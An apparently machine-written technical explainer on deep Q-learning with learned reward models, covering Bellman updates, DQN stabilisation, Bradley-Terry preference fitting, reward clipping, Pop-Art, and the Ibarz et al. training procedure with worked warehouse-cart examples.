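# Deep Q-Learning with Learned Reward Functions

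## What are deep Q-learning and a learned reward function?

Deep Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward over time. A neural network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, using a table instead of a neural network to store the estimates. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind combined Q-learning with deep neural networks and tested the result on Atari video games.

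In those games the reward came from the score, but many tasks have no score. A learned reward function, or reward model, predicts how people (or other machines) would judge a piece of behaviour. It is usually a second neural network, and its output replaces the score during training.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something it can do there. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to predicting what comes next.

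Take a cart that collects parcels in a warehouse. Its state is its position and load, its actions are the turns open to it at a junction, and its reward might be 1 for a small parcel and 10 for a large one. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state, or assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

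$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ to the return, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds 9.70. As long as rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the return stays finite even for a task that never ends.

The cart has no map of the warehouse or list of where the parcels are, which is normal in reinforcement learning. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the field's central aim as using noisy samples to learn a policy with near-maximal long-term reward, without an accurate description of the environment.

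### The Q-function and the Bellman equation

The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the return defined above, and the subscript $\pi$ means that the policy chooses every action after the first. The function's values are called Q-values. An action's Q-value can differ widely from its reward. For example, turning into an empty corridor earns the cart a reward of 0, but the turn has a Q-value of at least 7.29 if a large parcel lies three steps away at the corridor's end.

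Of all the Q-functions, the one that matters most is $Q^*$, which belongs to the best possible policy. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by looking up the values for its current state and taking the largest, with no planning and no model of the warehouse. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. To see why the equation holds, suppose we already knew the best achievable values one step ahead. The value of an action now would then be its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the current action might lead to.

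$Q^*$ stands on both sides of the equation, which looks circular but in fact supplies a method. Start with any guess, compute the right-hand side from it, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, restate the standard result that each exact round shrinks the largest error in the guess by at least the factor $\gamma$. An exact round requires the transition probabilities, however, and the agent does not have them. Q-learning makes do with single observed transitions instead. From each one it computes a number called the Bellman target:

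$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards $y$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far one observation moves the estimate.

Suppose the cart's current estimate for turning left at a junction is 4. It turns left, picks up a small parcel for a reward of 1, and arrives at a second junction where its estimates for the three available turns are 6, 3 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bellman target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. The old estimate is 2.4 below the target, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the update raises it by a tenth of that difference, to 4.24.

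Most of that target, 5.4 out of 6.4, is an estimate. Only the reward provides new information about what counts as success, and the agent learns about distant consequences only through many such updates, each of which passes value back by one step. The update also uses the value of the best next action (the 6), whether or not the cart takes that action. This makes Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best policy from data that some other policy produced, including old data.

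### The deep Q-network

A table of Q-values works for a small warehouse but is impractical for a video game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the last four screen images as the state, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Each state therefore contains 28,224 numbers, so an agent will seldom meet exactly the same state twice. They replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, a kind suited to images. This Q-network, with weights $\theta$, takes the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass gives every Q-value needed for the maximum.

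Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with a nonlinear network could diverge, meaning that its estimates did not settle on stable values. This happens partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and because the current estimates also determine which data come next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left looks best, samples from the left side of the screen will dominate training. If the estimates then change to favour moving right, the training data will shift to the right side too.

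Their remedy was a replay buffer. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the most recent million frames, and each training step samples 32 transitions at random. The samples come from many past versions of the policy, which Q-learning can use because it is off-policy. To keep gathering new experience, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the highest-valued action otherwise. In the 2013 experiments, $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.

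The version that DeepMind published in 2015 added a target network. In the plain method every change to $\theta$ also shifts the targets, so the network chases a goal that moves whenever it does. The 2015 algorithm computes the targets from a frozen copy of the network, with weights $\theta^-$, and refreshes the copy only every $C$ steps; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 as an example. Training then minimises the loss

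$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. The gradient treats the target as a constant. If the game ends at $s'$, the target is $r$ alone.

In each cycle of the algorithm, the agent acts, mostly greedily, and stores the transition. It then draws a random batch from the buffer, computes a Bellman target for each transition with the frozen copy, and takes one gradient step on $\theta$ to bring its predictions closer to those targets. Every $C$ steps it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$. The 2013 version, which had no separate target network, beat all earlier approaches on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. The 2015 agent played at a level comparable to a professional games tester across 49 games. In both cases the reward was the change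 in the game's score, clipped to between −1 and 1.

Later work has adjusted the two stabilising devices or done without them. Weissmann and colleagues proved, for the tabular case, that a constant interval between target-network updates is suboptimal and that the interval should grow geometrically during training. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both the large replay buffer and the target network. They used layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, and ran many copies of the environment in parallel. Their algorithm trains up to 50 times faster than a traditional deep Q-network. All these variants keep the reward term without specifying where the reward comes from.

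### Why learn the reward?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but does not satisfy the person who wrote it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even for a standard simulated walking task, designers build the reward by hand from terms for survival and forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

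Deep reinforcement learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person watch the agent and score every step would take far too much human time. Christiano and colleagues instead collected human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, fitted a reward function to them, and used that function to score the rest.

Three quantities here are easy to confuse. The true reward, $r$, expresses what the people concerned want. In experiments, researchers usually treat the game score as the true reward. They hide it from the agent during training and measure success with it afterwards. The learned reward, $\hat r$, is the reward model's prediction of the true reward for a single step. A Q-value predicts reward over the whole future, so a Q-network trained on $\hat r$ predicts future *learned* reward. Its Q-values can predict learned reward perfectly even if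 they are wrong about what people want.

The data for a reward model come from several sources. The most common in this report is comparisons, in which a judge sees two clips (short stretches of behaviour) and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could give absolute scores. Another source is demonstrations, which show the task done well. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, but usually many different rewards fit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations when rewards are linear in known features. A comparison can rank any two courses of action, whereas a demonstration only shows that one beats others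 from the same starting point.

A rating scores a single stretch of behaviour on a fixed scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers ratings, comparisons and demonstrations in one formal framework. Large language models can supply the comparisons instead of humans, or write the reward function outright. Yu and colleagues describe similar uses, based on visual observations, for vision-language models, which handle images as well as text.

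### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison says which clip is better and not by how much, so it takes an assumption to turn comparisons into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, it sets the probability that a judge prefers the first to

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

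Dividing through shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, $\Delta$, and equals $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model's predictions add up to 3.2 over the first clip and 2.2 over the second. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Sums of 103.2 and 102.2 would give the same probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that equal sums give 0.5 and that the absolute level of the reward has no effect on the prediction.

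Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the judge chose the first clip, the reverse if the second, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a judge who picks the first clip adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. One who picks the second adds about 1.31, and the resulting gradient on the difference is nearly three times as large, in the opposite direction. If 73 judges in 100 choose the first clip, a difference of 1 fits them best. The model thus reads the size of a reward difference off the rate at which judges disagree, which is a strong thing to assume about people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes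 the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and its result as a proxy rather than an absolute measurement.

When several objectives matter at once, designers often combine $m$ separate rewards, learned or hand-written, into one weighted sum, in which the weight vector $w$ says how much each objective counts:

$$\hat r_w(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \hat r_i(s,a)$$

### Two stages, two kinds of error

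A deep Q-learning agent with a learned reward function uses two fitted functions, a reward model and a Q-network, and either can be wrong. The reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons, on careless ones, or on none from the situations the agent later reaches. The Q-network may fit its targets badly, or spread errors in its own estimates from one state to the next.

In the cart example, an error in the reward model and an error in the Q-network can produce the same wrong target. The correct target was $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. If the reward model scores the small parcel at 2 when its true reward is 1, the target becomes 7.4. If the reward is right but the Q-network values the best next turn at 7.11 instead of 6, the target is again 7.4. We can't tell from the target alone which error occurred, though a reward error calls for better judgements and a Q-network error calls for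 better optimisation.

The mathematics separates errors in fitting the Q-function from errors in the learned reward. Weissmann and colleagues show that after each round of target updates, the expected distance from $Q^*$ is at most $\gamma$ times the previous distance plus the error made in fitting that round. Here $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-function for whatever reward the algorithm receives, so driving the fitting error to zero brings the agent to the best policy for the learned reward $\hat r$ but does not reduce any gap between $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$. The two errors are harder to separate in experiments, because the usual test of a reward model is to train an agent on it and measure the true reward the agent collects. Yu and colleagues caution that this measure also depends on the training algorithm and on chance in the environment, so a poor score may reflect a bad reward model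 or a good one with a badly trained Q-network.

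## What does the original deep Q-network assume about its reward?

The deep Q-network of 2013 took its reward from the emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console and outputs each change in the score. Mnih and colleagues did not have to ask whether this reward was correct, because a high score was the goal. A reward model's predictions may lack properties that a game score automatically has.

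The original deep Q-network assumes that the agent observes the reward at every step, that the reward is correct by definition, that the rule producing the reward does not change during training, that the reward depends only on the current state and action, that it is a single number, and that its scale is bounded and known. The mathematics requires some of these six assumptions, and others were conveniences of the Atari experiments. The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning helps separate the two groups.

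### The tabular convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with a discount factor below 1, a table of Q-values converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- No reward is larger in size than some fixed number.
- Rewards and next states may be random, but the mean reward and the probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and action.
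- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes on successive visits satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$.

The infinite sum lets the updates correct any starting error, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise in the updates die out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit satisfies both conditions, but the constant 0.1 in the cart example fails the second. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits may seem a strong condition, but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with a weaker one. The visits may come in any order, so the agent does not have to learn from one continuous run.

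Their proof builds an artificial decision process out of the agent's own records. Each card in a deck records one transition, with the newest card on top. To take action $a$ in state $s$, a player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size for that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. The Q-table after $n$ updates is exactly the optimal Q-function of this game with $n$ cards. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards, transition frequencies, and optimal values approach those of the real environment.

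The proof does not depend on where the rewards come from. If a reward model produces them, the table converges to the optimal values for the learned reward. Random errors that are fresh on every visit average out, as the third condition allows. But a fixed reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same state and action, so further visits do not remove it.

A reward rule that changes during training causes a different problem. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, reduce the reward part of the argument to a running average of the rewards for one state-action pair, which must converge to the right value. Suppose the reward model scores a small parcel at 2 for the first 1,000 visits and is then corrected to score it at 1. If picking up the parcel ends the task and the step size is $1/n$, the Q-value is the plain average of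 all the rewards so far. After another 1,000 visits, it is still 1.5. If the model never changes again, the Q-value eventually approaches 1, because the theorem holds for any starting values.

| Assumption | Does the tabular theorem need it? | Where the Atari agent got it | What happens when the reward is a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent observes the reward at every step | Yes, every update uses one | The emulator reports each change in score | The model scores every step, but people have judged only a few clips |
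| The reward is correct by definition | No, the values converge to the optimum for whatever reward arrives | The researchers chose the score as the goal | This fails: the optimum for the learned reward may be a poor policy for the true one |
| The rule does not change | Yes, at least from some point on | The rules of the game are fixed | This fails if the model keeps learning; reward relabelling updates the old entries in the buffer |
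| It depends only on the current state and action | Yes, for the mean reward | Frame stacking, an engineering choice, makes it roughly true | Judges may react to earlier events that the state leaves out |
| It is a single number | Yes, the update has to pick a highest value | A game has one score | Several objectives need a weight vector or another rule for combining them |
| Its scale is bounded and known | It must be bounded, but nobody has to know the bound | Reward clipping, an engineering choice, fixes the range | Comparisons leave the scale and offset open, so the designer has to set them |

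In many Atari games most rewards are 0, and Mnih and colleagues note that feedback about an action may arrive thousands of steps later. A reward of 0 is still an observation that the score did not change. When the reward is learned, the agent has only the reward model's estimate for a step that nobody has judged.

### Why a perfect reward is not enough

The theorem covers only lookup tables. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of storing the values. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for one state also changes the values of others, possibly including the next state whose value was used to compute the target.

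*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces its experiments with a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy (1997) that shows the danger. The first state, whose estimated value is a weight $w$, leads to the second, whose estimated value is $2w$. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. If $w$ starts at 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent updates only the first state, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. This is 0.8 above the current estimate, so a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.08. The second state's value rises too, which raises the next target to 1.944. Each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so after 100 updates $w$ is about 2,200, even though every reward was correct.

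If the agent instead updated the two states as often as its own policy visits them, the weight would shrink to 0. Divergence requires a combination that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation (here, the shared weight), bootstrapping (targets that contain the agent's own estimates) and off-policy learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of these are safe together. The deep Q-network has all three. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Q-values may diverge even when the agent samples every state-action pair often enough.

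Some guarantees extend beyond tabular Q-learning, but they are weaker or harder to apply. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, studied Q-values that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that the weights end up in a bounded region if the agent picks actions at random with probabilities that rise with their Q-values. This is much weaker than convergence to $Q^*$, which they also proved for the tabular case. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) proves convergence to $Q^*$ for networks, but one of its conditions is that no two settings of the weights give the same optimal function. Ordinary networks break this condition, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

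In experiments, Q-value estimates grew less severely than in the two-state example. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in magnitude. With plain Q-learning and no target network, estimates exceeded this limit in 61% of runs. Adding a target network made this much rarer. Estimates often passed a million, but they usually fell back below 100, and none grew without bound. Runs that exceeded the limit tended to play worse.

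The limit of 100 exists only because the reward's range is known. A reward model with no fixed output range gives no such limit, so inflated Q-values are harder to recognise.

### Reward clipping

Mnih and colleagues gave the Atari agent's rewards a known range by clipping them. During training, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zero rewards unchanged. They tested the agents on the unmodified games. Scores differ greatly in size between games, and larger rewards produce larger errors and therefore larger gradient steps, so clipping let them use the same learning rate for all seven games. They acknowledged that it could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

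Clipping is therefore already a deliberate misspecification, since the researchers wanted a high score but trained the agent on the clipped reward. In the warehouse, a small parcel is worth 1 and a large one 10, but clipping makes both worth 1. Suppose a left turn leads to small parcels one and two steps from now, and a right turn leads to a large parcel three steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ for left and $7.29$ for right. Clipping leaves the value of left at 1.71 but reduces the value of right to 0.73. A cart with perfect Q-values for the clipped reward therefore turns left and loses 5.58 of true return.

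van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, describe the general effect: the clipped agent maximises how often rewards come instead of their sum. In Pong this does no harm, because no reward there is larger than 1 in size. In Ms. Pac-Man, by their figures, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost at least 100 and as many as 1,600. The clipped agent treats them as equal and has no reason to prefer ghosts.

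### Pop-Art: learning the scale instead of fixing it

Simply removing the clipping brings back the problem of step size. If the targets double, the gradient steps in the network's lower layers grow fourfold, because both the error and the weights in the last layer scale with the targets. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues measured the typical gradient size for each of 57 games. Over the range that covered 95% of the games, the largest was more than a million times the smallest without clipping, and almost ten thousand times with it. Without clipping, any one step size would therefore be far too large for some games or far too small for others.

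Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the original rewards and rescales the Bellman targets. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The algorithm tracks a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network on

$$\tilde y = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Multiplying the network's output by $\sigma$ and adding $\mu$ recovers the Q-value. This creates a new difficulty, because a change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would shift every recovered Q-value, including those for states that have nothing to do with the latest target. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights $W$ and offset $b$ of the last layer at the same moment:

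$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

For example, if $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, an output of 0.4 represents a Q-value of $5 \times 0.4 + 10 = 12$. Suppose a few large targets then move both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to 20. Without the adjustment, the same output would now represent 28. The adjustment changes the output to −0.4, which keeps the Q-value at $20 \times (-0.4) + 20 = 12$.

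With Pop-Art, 95% of the typical gradient sizes fell roughly between 1 and 20. Pop-Art scored at least as well as an agent trained with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games. Both agents used Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimation. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points in Pop-Art's favour, and the mean difference was 34 points.

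These averages combine large gains on some games with large losses on others. The Pop-Art agent scored higher on Ms. Pac-Man because it learned to hunt ghosts. It also did much better on Centipede and Gopher, but substantially worse on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. The clipped agent's safer play earned more points in the long run. The researchers attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. A misspecified reward can thus lead to a higher true score than the correct reward if something else limits the agent's planning.

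The 2013 clipping rule is even less suitable for a reward model trained on comparisons than for a game. The rule depends on whether a reward is positive or negative, but comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Adding a large constant to every predicted reward would leave all comparisons between equally long segments of behavior unchanged, but clipping would then turn every reward into 1. Pop-Art avoids this problem and can adapt to a reward model whose scale drifts during training. It does not correct errors in the relative sizes of rewards. If the model predicts twice the reward for a large parcel as for a small one, when it should predict ten times as much, the rescaled targets contain the same error.

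### Frame stacking and rewards that depend on history

The theorem also requires the current state to determine the mean reward and the probability of each next state. A single Atari screen does not determine either. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the same frame can come just before a point is won or lost.

Mnih and colleagues dealt with this formally by treating the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state. Because every game ends eventually, this gives an enormous but finite Markov decision process, and even a score that depends on the entire history fits the assumption. But the network takes a fixed-size input, so in practice they stacked the last four frames. Four frames show how things are moving, which is enough when the reward depends only on the very recent past.

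A reward that depends on older events also breaks the assumption. Suppose the people who judge the cart dislike seeing it return to an aisle it has already searched. The reward for entering an aisle is 0 the first time and −4 on a repeat visit, but the cart's state contains only its position and load. If half the entries in the replay buffer are repeats, the squared loss pulls the reward part of the Q-value to −2, which is wrong for both first and repeat visits. If only one visit in four is a repeat later on, the average moves to −1, although the judges' standards have not changed. The theorem's third condition fails because the mean reward now depends on the policy as well as the state and action.

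Adding the missing fact to the state, here a record of the aisles already searched, fixes the problem. With a reward model, both networks need the added information. The Bradley-Terry formula sums rewards for single steps, so a reward model whose input is only the current state and action cannot represent a preference against repetition. A reward model that takes a longer history as input can, but the Q-network then needs the same history. Otherwise, the Q-network must give the same Q-value to two situations that the reward model scores differently.

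## How is a deep Q-network trained on a reward learned from comparisons?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on comparisons using policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning. Their reward model changed throughout training as new comparisons arrived, and they considered policy-gradient methods more robust to a changing reward. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly, using experience from its current policy, and then discards that experience. Theirs made one update for every 80 steps, five from each of 16 copies of a game played at once. A deep Q-network may keep a transition in its replay buffer for a million steps, so a mistaken reward stored there can distort the Q-values long after the reward model has improved.

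Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found a way round this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the first large study to combine deep Q-learning with a reward learned from comparisons. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Later researchers still alternated between playing, labelling and refitting the reward model, and still rescored old experience. Many dropped the demonstrations and changed how the algorithm picks clips.

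### Starting from demonstrations

A new agent acts almost at random, so its clips look much alike and a judge who compares them can teach it little. Ibarz and colleagues also estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They therefore gave the agent recordings of an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game.

The learner, DQfD, came from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues' *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). It keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently and adds a second loss to the usual Bellman loss. For a state $s$ in which the expert took action $a_E$, this loss is

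$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and a fixed positive number for every other action; Ibarz and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the expert turned the warehouse cart left, and the current Q-values for left, right and straight on are 4, 3.5 and 2. Adding the margin makes them 4, 4.5 and 3. The loss is the largest of these minus the Q-value for left, or 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. It reaches zero once the Q-value for left is at least 1 higher than the Q-value for every other action.

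Hester and colleagues explain that Q-learning on the demonstrations alone would fail because the expert never tried most of the possible actions, so the data doesn't keep those actions' Q-values realistic. The maximum in the Bellman target would select the highest of these arbitrary values, and further updates would spread it through the network.

### The training procedure

Ibarz and colleagues trained each agent in this order:

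1. They pretrained the Q-network on 20,000 batches of demonstrations. The reward model was still untrained and produced small random numbers, so the agent learned mainly from the margin loss.
2. The resulting policy played the game, and the algorithm drew 500 pairs of clips at random from its play. Each clip lasted 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds.
3. A judge marked one clip in each pair as better, called a tie, or rejected the pair as impossible to compare.
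4. They fitted the reward model to these labels, using 50,000 batches.
5. They pretrained the Q-network on another 60,000 batches of demonstrations, this time with meaningful rewards.
6. They then ran 500 rounds. In each round the agent played 100,000 steps and learned from the current reward model, the judge labelled new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trained on 6,250 batches drawn from all the labels so far.

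In some runs, the algorithm added 1,000 labels at the third step without asking a person. It paired each of the agent's clips with a clip from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels over 50 million agent steps. After the first 500 labels, the labelling rate fell roughly in proportion to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of steps in millions, from about 50 new labels per round at the start to 5 at the end. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience and would take about nine hours to produce at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. In most runs, the labels came from a synthetic oracle, a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward, but human contractors labelled the clips in some runs.

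The reward model took the same four stacked frames as the Q-network. It did not take the action as input, because adding it brought no improvement. Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the score on the screen, since a network could otherwise have read the reward from it.

A few thousand pairs is a small training set for a network that takes images as input. To limit overfitting, they held back about 37% of the labels for validation and adjusted the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, based on the gap between validation and training loss. They also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which limits how much a single odd label can affect the fit.

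### Keeping stored rewards up to date

An ordinary replay buffer stores a reward with every transition. Ibarz and colleagues stored transitions without rewards and used the current reward model to compute the rewards each time the agent drew a training batch.

The replay buffer held the agent's last million steps, or ten rounds of play. If rewards had been stored with the steps, one batch could have mixed outputs from about ten versions of the reward model. The problem would have been worse for the demonstrations, which never left the buffer and so would have kept their first rewards until the end of training.

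In the earlier cart example, a reward model that scored a small parcel at 2 instead of 1 raised the Bellman target from 6.4 to 7.4. If a later reward model corrects the score, the target stays at 7.4 until the stored reward is recomputed, which brings it back to 6.4.

However, reward relabelling corrects only the reward term of the target. The rest comes from the Q-network's own estimate for the next turn, which may also be too high if the cart learned it while small parcels scored 2. That estimate falls only as corrected values pass back from later states. They pass back one step per update, or three steps when DQfD uses targets that sum three rewards before adding an estimate.

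Old rewards also affect which transitions the Q-network trains on. DQfD uses prioritised replay, which draws a transition more often if the Q-network's last computed error on it was large. The algorithm computes that error when a transition enters the buffer and again whenever it draws the transition. When the reward model changes, a transition therefore keeps a priority based on the old reward until the algorithm next draws it.

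### Holding the reward model still

The reward model stayed fixed within each round, so during that time the agent had an ordinary reinforcement-learning task. It made a gradient step every four steps, or 25,000 per round, and refreshed its target network every 8,000 steps, about 12 times per round. Changing the reward model during a round would have shifted the Bellman targets further, in addition to the shifts from changes in the Q-network, which the target network is meant to slow down.

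The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning requires the reward rule to stop changing at some point. Here it changed until the last round, though the later changes were based on few new labels. With human judges it also changed less often than the schedule implies, because people labelled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

### Setting the scale and the zero point

Comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward, especially when the judge is consistent. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward difference depends on how often judgements of the same two clips disagree. If the judge always prefers the same clip, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The synthetic oracle is consistent in this way, so only regularisation keeps the reward model's outputs from growing.

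Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's outputs every 100,000 steps to have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment and report that this value matters for stability. Christiano and colleagues had used the same value for Atari, where it let them keep the learning settings they used with the real reward.

In DQfD, the reward scale also determines how strongly the demonstrations influence the agent, because the margin of 1 is fixed in Q-value units. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, play that scores one standard deviation above the mean at every step has a value of $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same play would have a value of 50, and a margin of 1 would have little effect. At 0.005, the value would be 0.5, which is smaller than the margin, so the agent would mostly imitate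 the demonstrations.

Setting the mean reward to 0 fixes the offset, which comparisons between clips of equal length also do not determine. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.05 to every reward raises every Q-value by 5 and leaves their order unchanged. A large offset still affects learning, because the network then has to fit values that are all far from zero.

### Hiding the ends of episodes

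The offset has a much larger effect when an episode can end. No rewards follow the last step, so the value after it is 0. If the learned reward averages +0.02 per step, playing on forever is worth 2, and the agent has an incentive to avoid the end. At −0.02 per step, it is worth −2, and the agent has an incentive to reach the end. The comparisons do not determine which offset is right.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates this effect. In one pair of tasks, the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or step into a state that ends the episode. Every true reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm whose learned rewards are all negative does badly on the first task and does well on the second by luck. An experimenter who ran only the second task would conclude that reward learning had worked.

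Ibarz and colleagues removed the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent. The game still restarted after the agent lost, but the agent received no signal of this and experienced each round as one long episode. They took this method from Christiano and colleagues, who had a different reason for using it. If an episode stops when a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task from that, even if it never sees a reward. To mark losing as bad, the synthetic oracle counted the end of a game as a penalty (except in Pong), and the reward model had to learn that penalty from the comparisons.

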